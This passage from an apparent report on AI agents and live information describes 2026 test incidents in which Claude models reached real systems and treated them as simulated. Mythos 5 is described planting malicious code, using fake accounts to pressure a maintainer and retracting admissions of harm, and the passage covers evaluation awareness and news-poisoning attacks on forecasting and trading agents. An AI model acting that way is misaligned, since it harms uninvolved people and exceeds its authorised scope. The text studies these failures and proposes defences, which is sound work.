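In one replay, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2 per cent or less. In 56 per cent of the cases where it had admitted some possibility of harm, it withdrew the admission when asked the same question. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent.

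Stronger evidence that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. Adding signs of a real system just before it committed to its plan raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent of replays, about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 per cent of replays.

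Timing also mattered. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when a reminder of which systems were in scope was the last thing in its context, but 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. An agent on a live stream may take hundreds of turns in a day, so a single warning at the start of the day is unlikely to be enough. A deployer would do better to repeat the warning before each action that could do serious harm.

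### Permission and a way to stop

The replays make the research model's decision to stop look less reassuring. When the researchers restarted it from the point where it recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. Earlier in the original run, it had tested at length whether the internet was real and found a genuine security certificate, but still concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. It reached the same kind of conclusion in 75 per cent of replays of that period.

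The same model gave up readily when its instructions allowed it. In one set of replays, it could end the task without penalty if the test environment failed, and it did so every time within four turns of discovering that its original target had shut down. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the January incident had tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it from ending the task. If an agent can't stop until it succeeds, it has a reason to believe whatever lets it continue.

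Being told that access was not permitted changed Opus 4.7's behaviour far more than evidence that the company was real. The model already accepted that the company was real, so adding a record of the company's registration made almost no difference. It continued to engage with the site in 67 per cent of replays with the record and 69 per cent without it. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 per cent, nearly all of it read-only. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

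An agent therefore needs to check whether it is allowed to do something even when it can't tell whether its surroundings are real. When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75 per cent of the time. When they then asked who had given the authorisation, which the model had not considered on its own, it acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted.

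The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the incidents as a supply-chain problem in evaluations, because one partner built all four tests. That explains how the models reached real systems, but not why most of them continued after seeing evidence that the systems were real.

Anthropic's findings are also limited because the company was investigating its own models and used other language models to classify most of the answers. The replays started partway through runs that had already gone wrong, which may have made further misconduct more likely. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis.

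It has also given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. No findings appear to be public yet. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

### A similar incident with the internet left on

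The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left internet access on when it tested Mythos 5 in late July, so an accidental connection cannot explain what the model did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to an open-source software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

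iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real". It still appears to have treated the project's developers as part of the test. This mistake is harder to correct than a belief that everything is fake, because proof that a website is real doesn't show that the people using it are.

Later replays suggest that a warning works best before an attack begins. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of replays without an early warning about harm to real people, and in 13 per cent with one. Once the attack was under way, the model abandoned it in 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent when researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real.

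Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found Mythos 5 kept attempting attacks even after it was repeatedly informed that its targets were real people with no part in the test. Mythos 5 may be an unusually bad case, since Kumari also reports that three other models started the attack in 0 to 13 per cent of Anthropic's replays.

### How sure an agent should be

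A simple rule shows how confident an agent should be before it acts on the belief that nothing is real. It is an illustration, not a rule that any of these organisations is known to use. Suppose an action gains *B* if the agent is in a simulation and does harm *H* if it is in the real world. If *p* is the probability that it is in a simulation, the average value of acting is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*

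Doing nothing is worth zero, so the agent should act only when

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If the harm is 99 times the gain, the agent must be more than 99 per cent sure that it is in a simulation.

In the replay described above, Mythos 5 first put the chance of a real target at 5 per cent, so *p* was 0.95. With *H* at 99 times *B*, acting would have led to an average loss of 4*B* (0.95*B* − 0.05 × 99*B*), so by its own estimate the model should have stopped. It later revised the chance to between 1 and 2 per cent or less, which brought *p* close to the threshold or past it. The rule gives no protection if an agent can adjust *p* to suit a plan it has already chosen. A deployer could instead ask a fresh copy of the model to estimate *p*, since the fresh copies judged Mythos 5's evidence better than the original had.

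New evidence should also move the estimate quickly. Suppose an agent starts out 99 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, or odds of 99 to 1, because its developer said so. If it sees something ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, the odds fall to 9.9 to 1, which is about 91 per cent. A second, independent observation of the same strength brings them to roughly even, so two good clues should leave even a very confident agent unsure. However, a skilful simulation produces many of the same clues as the real internet, and those clues should shift the odds by much less than a factor of ten.

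At the venue, doing nothing can be the dangerous choice. An agent that dismisses a gale warning as a drill saves an evening's takings if it is right, but leaves visitors in the storm if it is wrong. The rule still works if *B* is the gain from ignoring a drill and *H* is the harm from ignoring a real storm. Because injuries are much worse than lost ticket money, the agent should treat nearly every warning as real.

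### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. A model that suspects this may behave differently, so test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in deployment. People usually worry that a model will behave better when it thinks someone is watching. The 2026 incidents suggest that a model can also behave worse because it thinks nothing is at stake.

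Anthropic found signs of both. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13 per cent of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27 per cent when researchers described its answer as a private note the operators would not read. Anthropic considers this effect small, but it suggests that the expected audience influenced what the model admitted.

To study the second problem, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code or deceiving a person, in 82 per cent of 150 runs. The newer Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 33 per cent and Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent. In every harmful run, the model had said it believed something was fake. In 76 per cent of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 took the whole environment to be fake. In the other 24 per cent, it accepted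 that the computer systems were real but took the people it met for bots or actors.

Because no model did severe harm without such a belief, the rate of harmful runs is the product of two shares:

harmful runs = runs in which the model concludes that something is fake × share of those runs in which it then does harm

The two newer models had lower figures for both. But to predict how they would behave in deployment, researchers need to know how often a model will conclude that a real situation is fake. A simulated exercise cannot measure this, because a model that calls it fake is right. Some of the exercises may also have been easy to identify as fake, because another language model wrote the messages from supposed humans, and Anthropic accepts that they may have read like a model's writing.

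The rates of 31 and 33 per cent are therefore hard to interpret. The models may have correctly recognised a crude simulation, or they may have persuaded themselves of a convenient belief. Anthropic also notes that its automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raises the rates. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better. The possible explanations are improved training and awareness of the evaluation, and they lead to very different predictions about how the models will behave in deployment.

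Researchers cannot tell whether a model believes its environment is real just by reading what it writes, because it may leave its doubts unstated. Anthropic used experimental tools that translate a model's internal activity into words to examine 234 actions in which Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated. In 44 of them, the tools found signs that the model represented the environment as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce false explanations.

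### Whether to deceive an agent under test

A realistic test usually requires the agent to believe something false. If the venue's owner tells the agent that Tuesday's gale is a drill, the test only shows how the agent behaves in drills. Misleading software is much better than exposing visitors to a real gale. The argument is stronger for a model that might help someone attack a hospital, because its developers have to find out whether it would before they release it.

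Anthropic accepts part of this argument in its constitution, the document that describes how it wants Claude to think and behave. It says that it cares about being honest with Claude, but has to balance this against the need to test Claude in artificial scenarios that would be dangerous or impractical to stage for real. It also asks Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal, and to consider the stakes if it were real. Mythos 5 did consider the stakes when it wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, but it then gave reasons to disregard them.

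In *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden (2025), a researcher on AI risk, argues that people may one day need an AI system to believe them, for example when they offer it something in return for revealing that its goals differ from theirs. Such an offer is useless if the system has learned that its developers say whatever suits the test. Finnveden suggests that developers reserve a particular phrase for statements they guarantee to be true, and never use it in a deception. He doesn't call for an end to all deceptive tests.

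The Mythos 5 replays give this idea practical support. Of the cues about reality that researchers added, only the plain statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route. If testers often make such statements falsely, models may learn to ignore them, and developers will lose one of the few things that worked. A reserved phrase would also have to be hard to forge. If it were ordinary text, a stranger could put it in an email to the venue and make a false claim look as if the developer had guaranteed it.

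Critics of deceptive tests also suspect that fake scenarios teach models to doubt real ones. A model that has seen thousands of fake shops and inboxes in training has some reason to think the next one is fake too. Anthropic found some evidence of this. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation while behaving in a reckless, dishonest or destructive way. These episodes were concentrated in tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, some of which were unsolvable because of design mistakes.

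This falls far short of proving that false scenes caused the incidents. Anthropic found no single cause for the model's biased reasoning, and milder forms of it did not become more common during training. Adding more training scenarios designed to teach good conduct reduced the biased reasoning. What a model learns from a scene probably depends on which behaviour the training rewards there, as well as on whether the scene is artificial.

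Lying to an AI system may also wrong it if it has interests of its own. Anthropic treats Claude's moral status as an open question. The practical reasons to limit deception apply whether or not a model can be wronged.

Testers can avoid some deception by withholding information instead of stating something false. Anthropic could have listed the permitted systems and told the models nothing about whether the internet was real. Anthropic thinks a clear list would probably have kept them off the internet. But a list isn't enough by itself, because models in the later simulated exercise went outside the stated limits.

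The venue's owner could treat the agent much as employers treat staff, who know there will be fire drills but not when. At the start of the season, the owner could tell the agent that some alarms will be simulated, that it will not always know which, and that it should respond to all of them as real. The owner would then need separate software to disconnect the gates and the refund system during a drill, rather than relying on the agent's judgement. If that software failed, the agent might close the venue for a simulated storm, which would cost the owner an evening's takings but would not leave anyone exposed to a real storm.

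## How reliable sources are and how to cross-check them

A live feed can mislead the venue's agent even without an attack, because reporters make mistakes, gauges break and correct readings arrive late. If two feeds differ, one reading may be older, so the agent should compare when the measurements were taken before it treats either as wrong.

Missing coverage is harder to notice because nothing arrives. If the local news site has no report of a gas leak, there may be no leak, or no reporter may have heard about it. Silence is stronger evidence against a leak if the site reliably reports real ones. Suppose it reports 90 per cent of leaks within an hour. An hour of silence then cuts the odds of a leak to a tenth of what they were. If it reports only 20 per cent of leaks in that time, silence cuts the odds by a fifth.

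Copies make one report look like several. Ten websites can carry the same agency story, and two weather apps can take their readings from the same station. If the original is wrong, all the copies are wrong too.

The mere existence of accurate coverage can also mislead a model. Lu and Zhang found that their small forecasting systems were less accurate with genuine news than with none. The basic Qwen system's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.159 without articles and 0.250 with them. Its average forecast rose from 0.33 to 0.49, although only 15 per cent of the events happened. Journalists write about things that might happen, and the models seem to have treated the coverage itself as evidence that they would.

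### How accurately AI assistants relay the news

An agent may get its news from another AI system that has searched for and summarised it, which can introduce more mistakes. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published one of the largest tests of such systems, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs.

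The EBU and BBC (EBU, 2025) found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of the answers, most often with sourcing, and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20 per cent. The lower figure is a better guide to how often an agent would receive something false, because an answer with a poor citation can still be true. Gemini had significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant. In the BBC's results alone, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 per cent in its earlier study to 37 per cent.

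NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, measures only how often chatbots repeat claims it has already shown to be false. In its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the rate for ten leading chatbots rose from 18 per cent in August 2024 to 35 per cent in August 2025. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the rise to developers making chatbots decline fewer questions and letting them search the web. Both changes improved some answers but also gave chatbots more chances to find and repeat falsehoods.

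NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the rate for eleven chatbots was just over 28 per cent in January 2026. The audit used only ten claims, all false and already spreading online, so the rate does not show how often chatbots get ordinary news wrong.

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a more recent test with a better result. In July, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Half of the questions assumed that the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

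NPR also examined ordinary search results and the AI summaries that appear above them. It counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. By that standard, search engines failed more often than chatbots but less often than the AI summaries. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. The first objection is reasonable for most people's searches, but it is weaker for an agent that follows breaking news, because such an agent will often encounter claims that nobody has checked yet.

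A citation doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claim. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found no support in the cited sources for about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated. An agent that relies on summaries should open the cited page and look for the claim before it acts.

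### Planted falsehoods or gaps in coverage

Researchers disagree about why chatbots repeat state propaganda. One explanation is that propagandists publish large numbers of false articles so that AI systems will find them. The Decoder reports that NewsGuard has documented Russian networks that systematically target AI models. In August 2025, NewsGuard tested whether chatbots would repeat a Russian operation's claim that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep.

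Another explanation is that chatbots repeat falsehoods when they can find little else. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that his working paper found more inaccurate answers on topics with many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

NPR's results give some support to each side. Chatbots mostly cited state-controlled or state-aligned sites at rates similar to search engines, which suggests that propagandists have no more influence over chatbots than over search engines. But those sites appeared more often in the answers of Anthropic's Claude when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The sites may have misled Claude. Alternatively, a shortage of reliable reports may have both brought more state-aligned sites into its results and left it without the information to correct them.

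Both explanations can be true, since a planted story faces the least competition on a topic nobody else has covered, but they call for different remedies. Search companies should block the networks if seeding is the main cause, while someone needs to publish accurate reports if the main cause is gaps in coverage. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checks can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data, but this is too late for an agent that reads a story minutes after it appears. That agent should treat the truth of a claim found only on unfamiliar sites as unknown, even if nobody has contradicted it.

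Searching in several languages can fill some gaps. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that the only existing debunking of one conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and that a chatbot had found it for him. But many sources in one language may depend on the same government. A study in *Nature*, also cited by NPR, found that models gave more positive answers about China's leaders when asked in Chinese, and found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom.

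### The AI radio stations

Even a steady stream of true news can lead an agent astray. Andon Labs, which tests how AI agents behave when running businesses, gave four models a radio station each. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports that Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok began with the same prompt and $20. Each chose the music and programmes, handled the money and listeners, and had to find its own sponsors.

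Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, used its station for political activism. It named the victim of a shooting in Minneapolis by ICE (the US immigration enforcement agency), condemned the White House and spent the rest of its budget on protest songs. Andon Labs thought its fixation on this event was "probably arbitrary". Different news would probably have led it to campaign for another cause in the same way.

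The experiment had only one station per model, so it can't separate the effect of the news from chance or from the particular model. Still, checking sources would not have prevented this failure, because the shooting was real and the agent gave the story far more weight than its job as a radio presenter required. A deployer could limit how much of the context one story may fill, or regularly restart the agent with only its original instructions and a short factual record.

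### When agreement is evidence

Independent corroboration is agreement between sources that did not get the claim from one another or from a common origin. Its value is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose an odd number *n* of sources each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a gale at the venue. Each is wrong with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is wrong is

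*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), added up from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*

Here *k* is the number of sources that are wrong, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* sources out of *n*. For three sources that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, this gives 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8 per cent. With five such sources, it falls to 0.9 per cent.

When three sources are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, and 10 per cent of the time if all three are copies of one source. If the two cases are equally likely, the probability of a wrong majority is the average, 6.4 per cent. A deployer who isn't sure where the sources got their information can therefore expect much less protection than three independent sources would give.

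The formula also assumes that each source is right more often than not. If each is wrong 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65 per cent of the time. Sources could be wrong more often than right in the first minutes of a convincing hoax, when most sites that mention the story are repeating it.

Software can look for signs of copying, such as identical wording or quotations, a shared news agency or the same station code. A shared mistake is an especially strong sign, because two reporters are unlikely to misspell a name in the same way by chance. But rewriting a story with a language model can remove many of these signs without adding evidence. The assistants that the EBU and BBC tested sometimes made a story's origin harder to trace by attributing syndicated stories to the wrong source, an error listed in the toolkit the broadcasters published with their study.

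The agent also has to confirm that a named source said what others attribute to it. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video that imitated the magazine, and pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread it. A search of the magazine's own site would have found no such story, even if the number of websites repeating it made it look well supported.

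Meta AI did add that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer. A summary for an agent could easily leave that out. The venue's software should store the number of independent origins in a separate field so that the agent or a fixed rule can use it before acting.

### Combining readings from sensors

Sensors usually report amounts, so a majority vote is not always possible. In an invented example, three gauges near the venue report winds of 31, 33 and 58 kilometres an hour, and the third gauge is faulty. The owner's rule is to close at 40. The average is 40.7, so the faulty reading would close the venue. The median, the middle value once the readings are in order, is 33, so the venue would stay open.

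The median works as long as fewer than half the readings are faulty. However wrong the third gauge is, it can't move the median outside the range of the other two readings. But if two of the agent's three feeds repeat the faulty gauge, the agent receives 33, 58 and 58, the median is 58, and the venue closes. The software should remove duplicates of the same physical measurement before it takes the median.

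An unusual reading may also be correct. When a storm arrives from the west, the westernmost gauge registers it first, while two gauges further east still show calm air. The median of the three would not reflect the storm until a second gauge registered it. It is safer to estimate the wind from the median and treat the outlying reading as a reason to check again immediately. At the Paris airport, comparison with nearby stations revealed a suspicious reading, but the same comparison could make a real local gust look suspicious.

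Keith Marzullo, a computer scientist, developed a method in the 1980s that treats each sensor reading as an interval based on the sensor's margin of error. If at most *f* of *n* sensors are faulty, the true value must lie at a point shared by at least *n* − *f* intervals. The method returns the smallest interval that contains all such points.

With a margin of 3 kilometres an hour, the first three readings become 28 to 34, 30 to 36, and 55 to 61. To find the overlap, software sorts the ends of the intervals and goes through them in order, adding one to a count when an interval begins and subtracting one when it ends. If no more than one gauge is faulty, the true value lies where at least two intervals overlap, which is only between 30 and 34. That whole range is below the limit of 40, so the venue can stay open. A range of 37 to 43 would have included the limit, and the agent would have known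 that the readings did not settle whether the venue could stay open.

Marzullo's method can also detect that its assumptions are wrong. If the intervals were 28 to 34, 40 to 46, and 55 to 61, no two would overlap, so either more than one gauge would be faulty or the stated margins would be too small. The method fails when there are more faulty sensors than assumed and they agree with each other. If one working gauge reads 33 and two faulty ones read 58, it returns 55 to 61 and gives no warning. Computers use a modified version of the method to choose between internet time servers, where servers that rely on the same faulty clock can cause the same problem.

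### Defences for forecasting systems

Lu and Zhang tested three defences on the basic Qwen system against the false news articles that had flipped 74 per cent of its eligible forecasts towards "yes". The first was an allow-list that accepted only the 2,000 most frequent of about 10,600 publishers in a collection. False articles from obscure publishers then flipped 14 per cent of forecasts, about as many as change by chance, and the system's accuracy on genuine news barely changed.

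When the researchers put approved publishers' names on the same false articles, the rate rose to 77 per cent. The allow-list checked the publisher's name, which anyone who supplies an article can write. An allow-list therefore needs proof that an article came from the named publisher, and it still fails if that publisher makes a mistake or loses control of its account. The check also has to run in ordinary software rather than in the model, because the model's forecasts barely depended on the publisher's name.

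In the second defence, the system made a separate forecast from each article and one without any articles, then took the median. This improved its Brier score on genuine news from 0.250 to 0.222, since having many articles could no longer push the forecast up. One false article flipped 18 per cent of forecasts, compared with 56 per cent without the defence. Lu and Zhang treat the 18 per cent rate as no more than chance, although they put the chance rate at 12 to 13 per cent.

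Five false articles still flipped 52 per cent. The system typically combined about seven forecasts, so five false articles could supply most of them and control the median, as the two copies of the faulty wind gauge did. An attacker can easily publish more articles. Grouping articles by origin and giving each origin one forecast would strengthen the defence, but only if the system could detect that five differently worded articles had the same author.

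The third defence looked for text written by a machine. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 3 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between three equally likely tokens each time. The false articles had a median perplexity of 2.9 and the genuine ones 8.9. A filter set to reject 5 per cent of genuine articles removed every false one.

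The filter became much less effective when the researchers made the generating model choose less predictable words. It then caught 31 per cent of the false articles, and the rest flipped 67 per cent of forecasts. Even a perfect filter of this kind could not tell whether an article is true, because it only detects how the article was written. Honest publishers use language models too, and official weather warnings often follow a fixed wording, which may make them easy to predict, so the filter could block the messages the venue's agent most needs.

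Lu and Zhang recommend combining several checks, including a comparison with prediction markets. The market gave Tether a 9 per cent chance of becoming insolvent while the attacked system gave it 95 per cent, a gap large enough to justify a pause. Across the 500 questions, market prices had a Brier score of 0.074, far better than any of the systems' scores. However, the researchers never published their false articles, so the articles could not have misled traders. In a real attack, the market price might move as well.

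### Defences for trading agents

A larger model is a limited defence. In Wang and Saxena's October study, five strong attacks changed 65 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's decisions and 44 per cent of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's context included real indicators that contradicted the invented ones, but nothing that contradicted the story about an arrested chief executive. A model can check a claim only against the evidence it has received. Even with contradicting evidence, it may be misled, since the same invented indicators changed 60 per cent of GPT-5's decisions.

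The researchers also tested whether several agents could protect one another. They used eight stocks and one text for each of the five techniques, and ran each combination five times. The same trading agent came last in every arrangement.

| Arrangement | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Reads the news and the prices, then decides | 75% |
| Debate | Three analysts exchange views for two rounds, then the trader acts on the discussion | 74% |
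| Linear pipeline | A news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader | 28% |
| Star pipeline | Three analysts report separately to an aggregator, which reports to the trader | 9% |

Debate failed because the analysts had all read the same false story. After two rounds they appeared to agree, and the trader took their agreement as confirmation. The attack's success rate was even higher, at 84 per cent, when measured against the decisions the debating agents made without interference.

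In the star pipeline, one analyst looked at the company's business, another at price indicators and the third at market opinion. The aggregator compared their reports and gave the trader a cautious summary, which the trader usually did not act on. The false story still appeared in an intermediate agent's output in every run, so the pipeline limited trading on the story but did not remove it. The analysts also all read the same feed. If the attacker corrupted the price data along with the news, the three reports might agree, and the aggregator would have no other source to check them against.

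It is also unclear how much genuine news the star pipeline would ignore. Without an attack, it traded in only one of the eight stocks, the same number as the single agent. This suggests that it was not simply refusing to trade, but eight stocks are too few to be sure. The study did not report how the pipeline would respond to true news of an arrest. Wang and Saxena argue that anyone who tests a defence should report both the attacks it stops and the genuine news it blocks.

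A cautious trading setting also had a mixed effect. It reduced the average success rate of attacks across five stocks to 28 per cent, from 55 per cent on the medium setting and 70 per cent on the aggressive one. The whole reduction came from the three stocks the agent had planned to hold, for which the rate fell to zero. Attacks on the two it had planned to buy still succeeded 70 per cent of the time.

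Wang and Saxena also propose requiring agreement between separate feeds and capping what a single unverified item can change, but they did not measure either defence in that study. A cap of 10 per cent of the agent's $20,000 would have cut its typical purchase after a false story from about $16,000 to $2,000. The cap would have to cover all related items together, or an attacker could publish ten stories and use the allowance ten times. Some actions, such as closing a gate at the venue, can't be scaled down in this way, and the fear they cause ticket-holders can't be undone.

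Wang and Saxena's September study gives some evidence for limits outside the model. In its simulated market, automatic halts and hard limits on losses prevented the crashes that a false headline caused without them. These controls did not depend on detecting that the headline was false. They also reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found none that both checked where news came from and compared it with other sources. Seven had published code, none of which enforced a loss or position limit outside the model.

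### What a signature proves

A digital signature can prevent the false labels that defeated the allow-list. The publisher uses a secret key to produce a code from the contents of an item. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the code was made with the secret key, and changing a single character of the item makes the check fail. The venue's software could reject an unsigned weather warning before the agent read it.

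Content credentials apply the same idea to media by attaching a signed record of a file's origin and edits. The best-known standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. In *Reckoning with AI Agents*, a summary of an Oxford symposium held in the summer of 2025, Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert report progress on signing images and video, but no comparable solution for text. A signature works on any file, but publishers and software companies have to agree on a format, and the signature has to survive when somebody copies a paragraph or a reseller shortens the text.

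A valid signature proves where a message came from, but not that it is true. A camera can sign a photograph of a staged accident, and a company can sign a false statement about its own revenue. Signatures would have exposed the fake Emulex press release if traders had expected the company to sign its announcements. They would have stopped the false tweet about the White House only if the Associated Press had kept its signing key separate from the hacked account.

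Old items can also pass a signature check, for example if someone resends last August's gale warning. The signed contents must therefore include the date, place and period of validity, and software has to compare the date and period with the current time. It should check the signature and these details before it converts or summarises the warning, since either step changes the text and makes the signature invalid.

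Wang and Saxena suggest that trading agents could act only on claims that the company concerned has confirmed through an official channel, such as an SEC filing. They recognise that early reports of real events lack this confirmation. For example, news of a chief executive's arrest can break before the company confirms it.

### The costs of checking

Any rule for combining sources has to balance false alarms against missed emergencies. For example, gales might occur on one evening in fifty, and three independent sources might each miss 10 per cent of them and report a gale on 10 per cent of the other evenings.

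| The venue closes if | Real gales missed | Calm evenings with a false closure | Closures with a real gale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one source reports a gale | 0.1% | 27.1% | 7% |
| At least two do | 2.8% | 2.8% | 41% |
| All three do | 27.1% | 0.1% | 94% |

Gales are so rare that even when at least two of the three sources report one, the report is wrong more often than right. Closing may still be the right decision, because a missed gale can do far more harm than a wasted evening. Requiring all three sources to agree would be less safe, because visitors would still be there during more than a quarter of gales.

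The agent can require more evidence for actions that are harder to undo. After one report, it could warn the staff, stop letting people in and request a new reading, since it can reverse all of these within minutes. It could close the venue once a second source confirms the report, and issue refunds only after a person has confirmed the facts. This applies Wang and Saxena's proposed cap to actions that have no price.

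Checking also takes time. The star pipeline makes five model calls instead of one, and a second weather feed may not update for fifteen minutes. Waiting may cost a trader some profit, but if a stage roof is loose, a visitor beneath it may be injured while the agent waits. For emergencies, the owner should therefore set a deadline in advance. If nobody has confirmed the report by then, the agent takes the safer action. An attacker could exploit the deadline with a false alarm that is hard to check quickly, but that would usually cost the owner only an evening's income.

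Allow-lists harm the publishers they exclude, who never agreed to them. Lu and Zhang's list excluded about four-fifths of the publishers in their collection, and the forecasts got no worse. But most of the forecasting questions came from prediction markets, whose topics large outlets tend to cover. News of a burst pipe beside the venue is more likely to appear first on a neighbourhood news site that isn't on any such list. Requiring signatures could also exclude that site if its only editor has no time to manage keys.

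The venue's owner could let unfamiliar sources trigger a check but not an action. A report from the neighbourhood site would then prompt the agent to call the gas company, and the company's answer would determine whether the venue closes. Small publishers would still carry less weight than large ones, but a true report from one of them could reach someone who can confirm it.

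## Overseeing what an agent perceives

Source checks will miss some false items, and someone will then have to work out why the agent acted as it did, which takes more than a list of its actions. If the venue agent's context contains a gale forecast, closing the gates is the right response to it, even if the real evening is calm. An employee who sees only the closure and the messages to visitors has no reason to object.

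The false range readings in Dorzhiev's robot study create the same problem, because the log shows a sensed obstacle that appears to justify each movement. A safety monitor that blocks any wheel command the language model did not select would not help, since the model did select the stop or turn. A supervisor needs evidence from outside the falsified channel, such as a camera image of the empty floor, to see the mistake.

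### What to keep

A perception record is a stored copy of what an agent received, both as it arrived and as software passed it to the model, with times and sources. In this invented example, the venue's rule is to close if forecast gusts exceed 40 kilometres an hour, and the agent closed it on a calm evening. The record for one item might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Weather feed, delivered through a reseller, with the station code |
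| Times | Issued 17:20, received 17:36, passed to the model 17:38 |
| Raw item | The data exactly as they arrived, with a gust of 38 km/h |
| Text the model received | "Gusts of 61 km/h expected from 19:00" |
| Hash | A short code calculated from the raw item and the text |
| Decision that followed | Gates closed at 17:42 |

The record should also identify everything else in the context at 17:42, and the versions of the model and the conversion software. It should note failures too. If a second weather feed did not respond at 17:30 and the record omitted this, a reviewer could mistake the missing data for a forecast of calm weather.

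Ordinary software should write the record, because the agent may repeat its mistakes in its own account. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that logs the agent's tool calls and their effects and never relies on the agent's description of them. When the agent makes a new file from several inputs, the monitor lists all of them as the file's sources, even if it can't tell which ones the agent used. At the venue, a summary of twelve emails would carry the identifiers of all twelve, including the one that mattered and some that were irrelevant.

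The agent's saved notes need the same oversight. Zhang and colleagues recommend logging who or what changed each note and tagging every response with the notes the model used. A reviewer could then, for example, trace an improper refund in August to a sentence a supplier sent in May.

The hash makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns data of any length into a code of fixed length, and changing one character of the data produces a different code. Software can also link the records in a chain:

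*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is the newest record, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous code and H is the hash function. Altering an old record changes every code after it. The owner has to give the latest code to someone outside the company from time to time, because an insider who controls the whole chain could recalculate it. A matching code shows that nobody has changed the stored copy since the outsider received the code, but not that the original item was true.

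### Replaying the closure

The reviewer starts with the closure at 17:42 and lists the items in the context. After checking the hashes, the reviewer compares each raw item with the text the model received. The forecast gave 38 kilometres an hour, but the model received 61. The reviewer runs the stored item through the same version of the conversion software and gets 61 again, because the software treats 38 as miles an hour and converts it to kilometres an hour.

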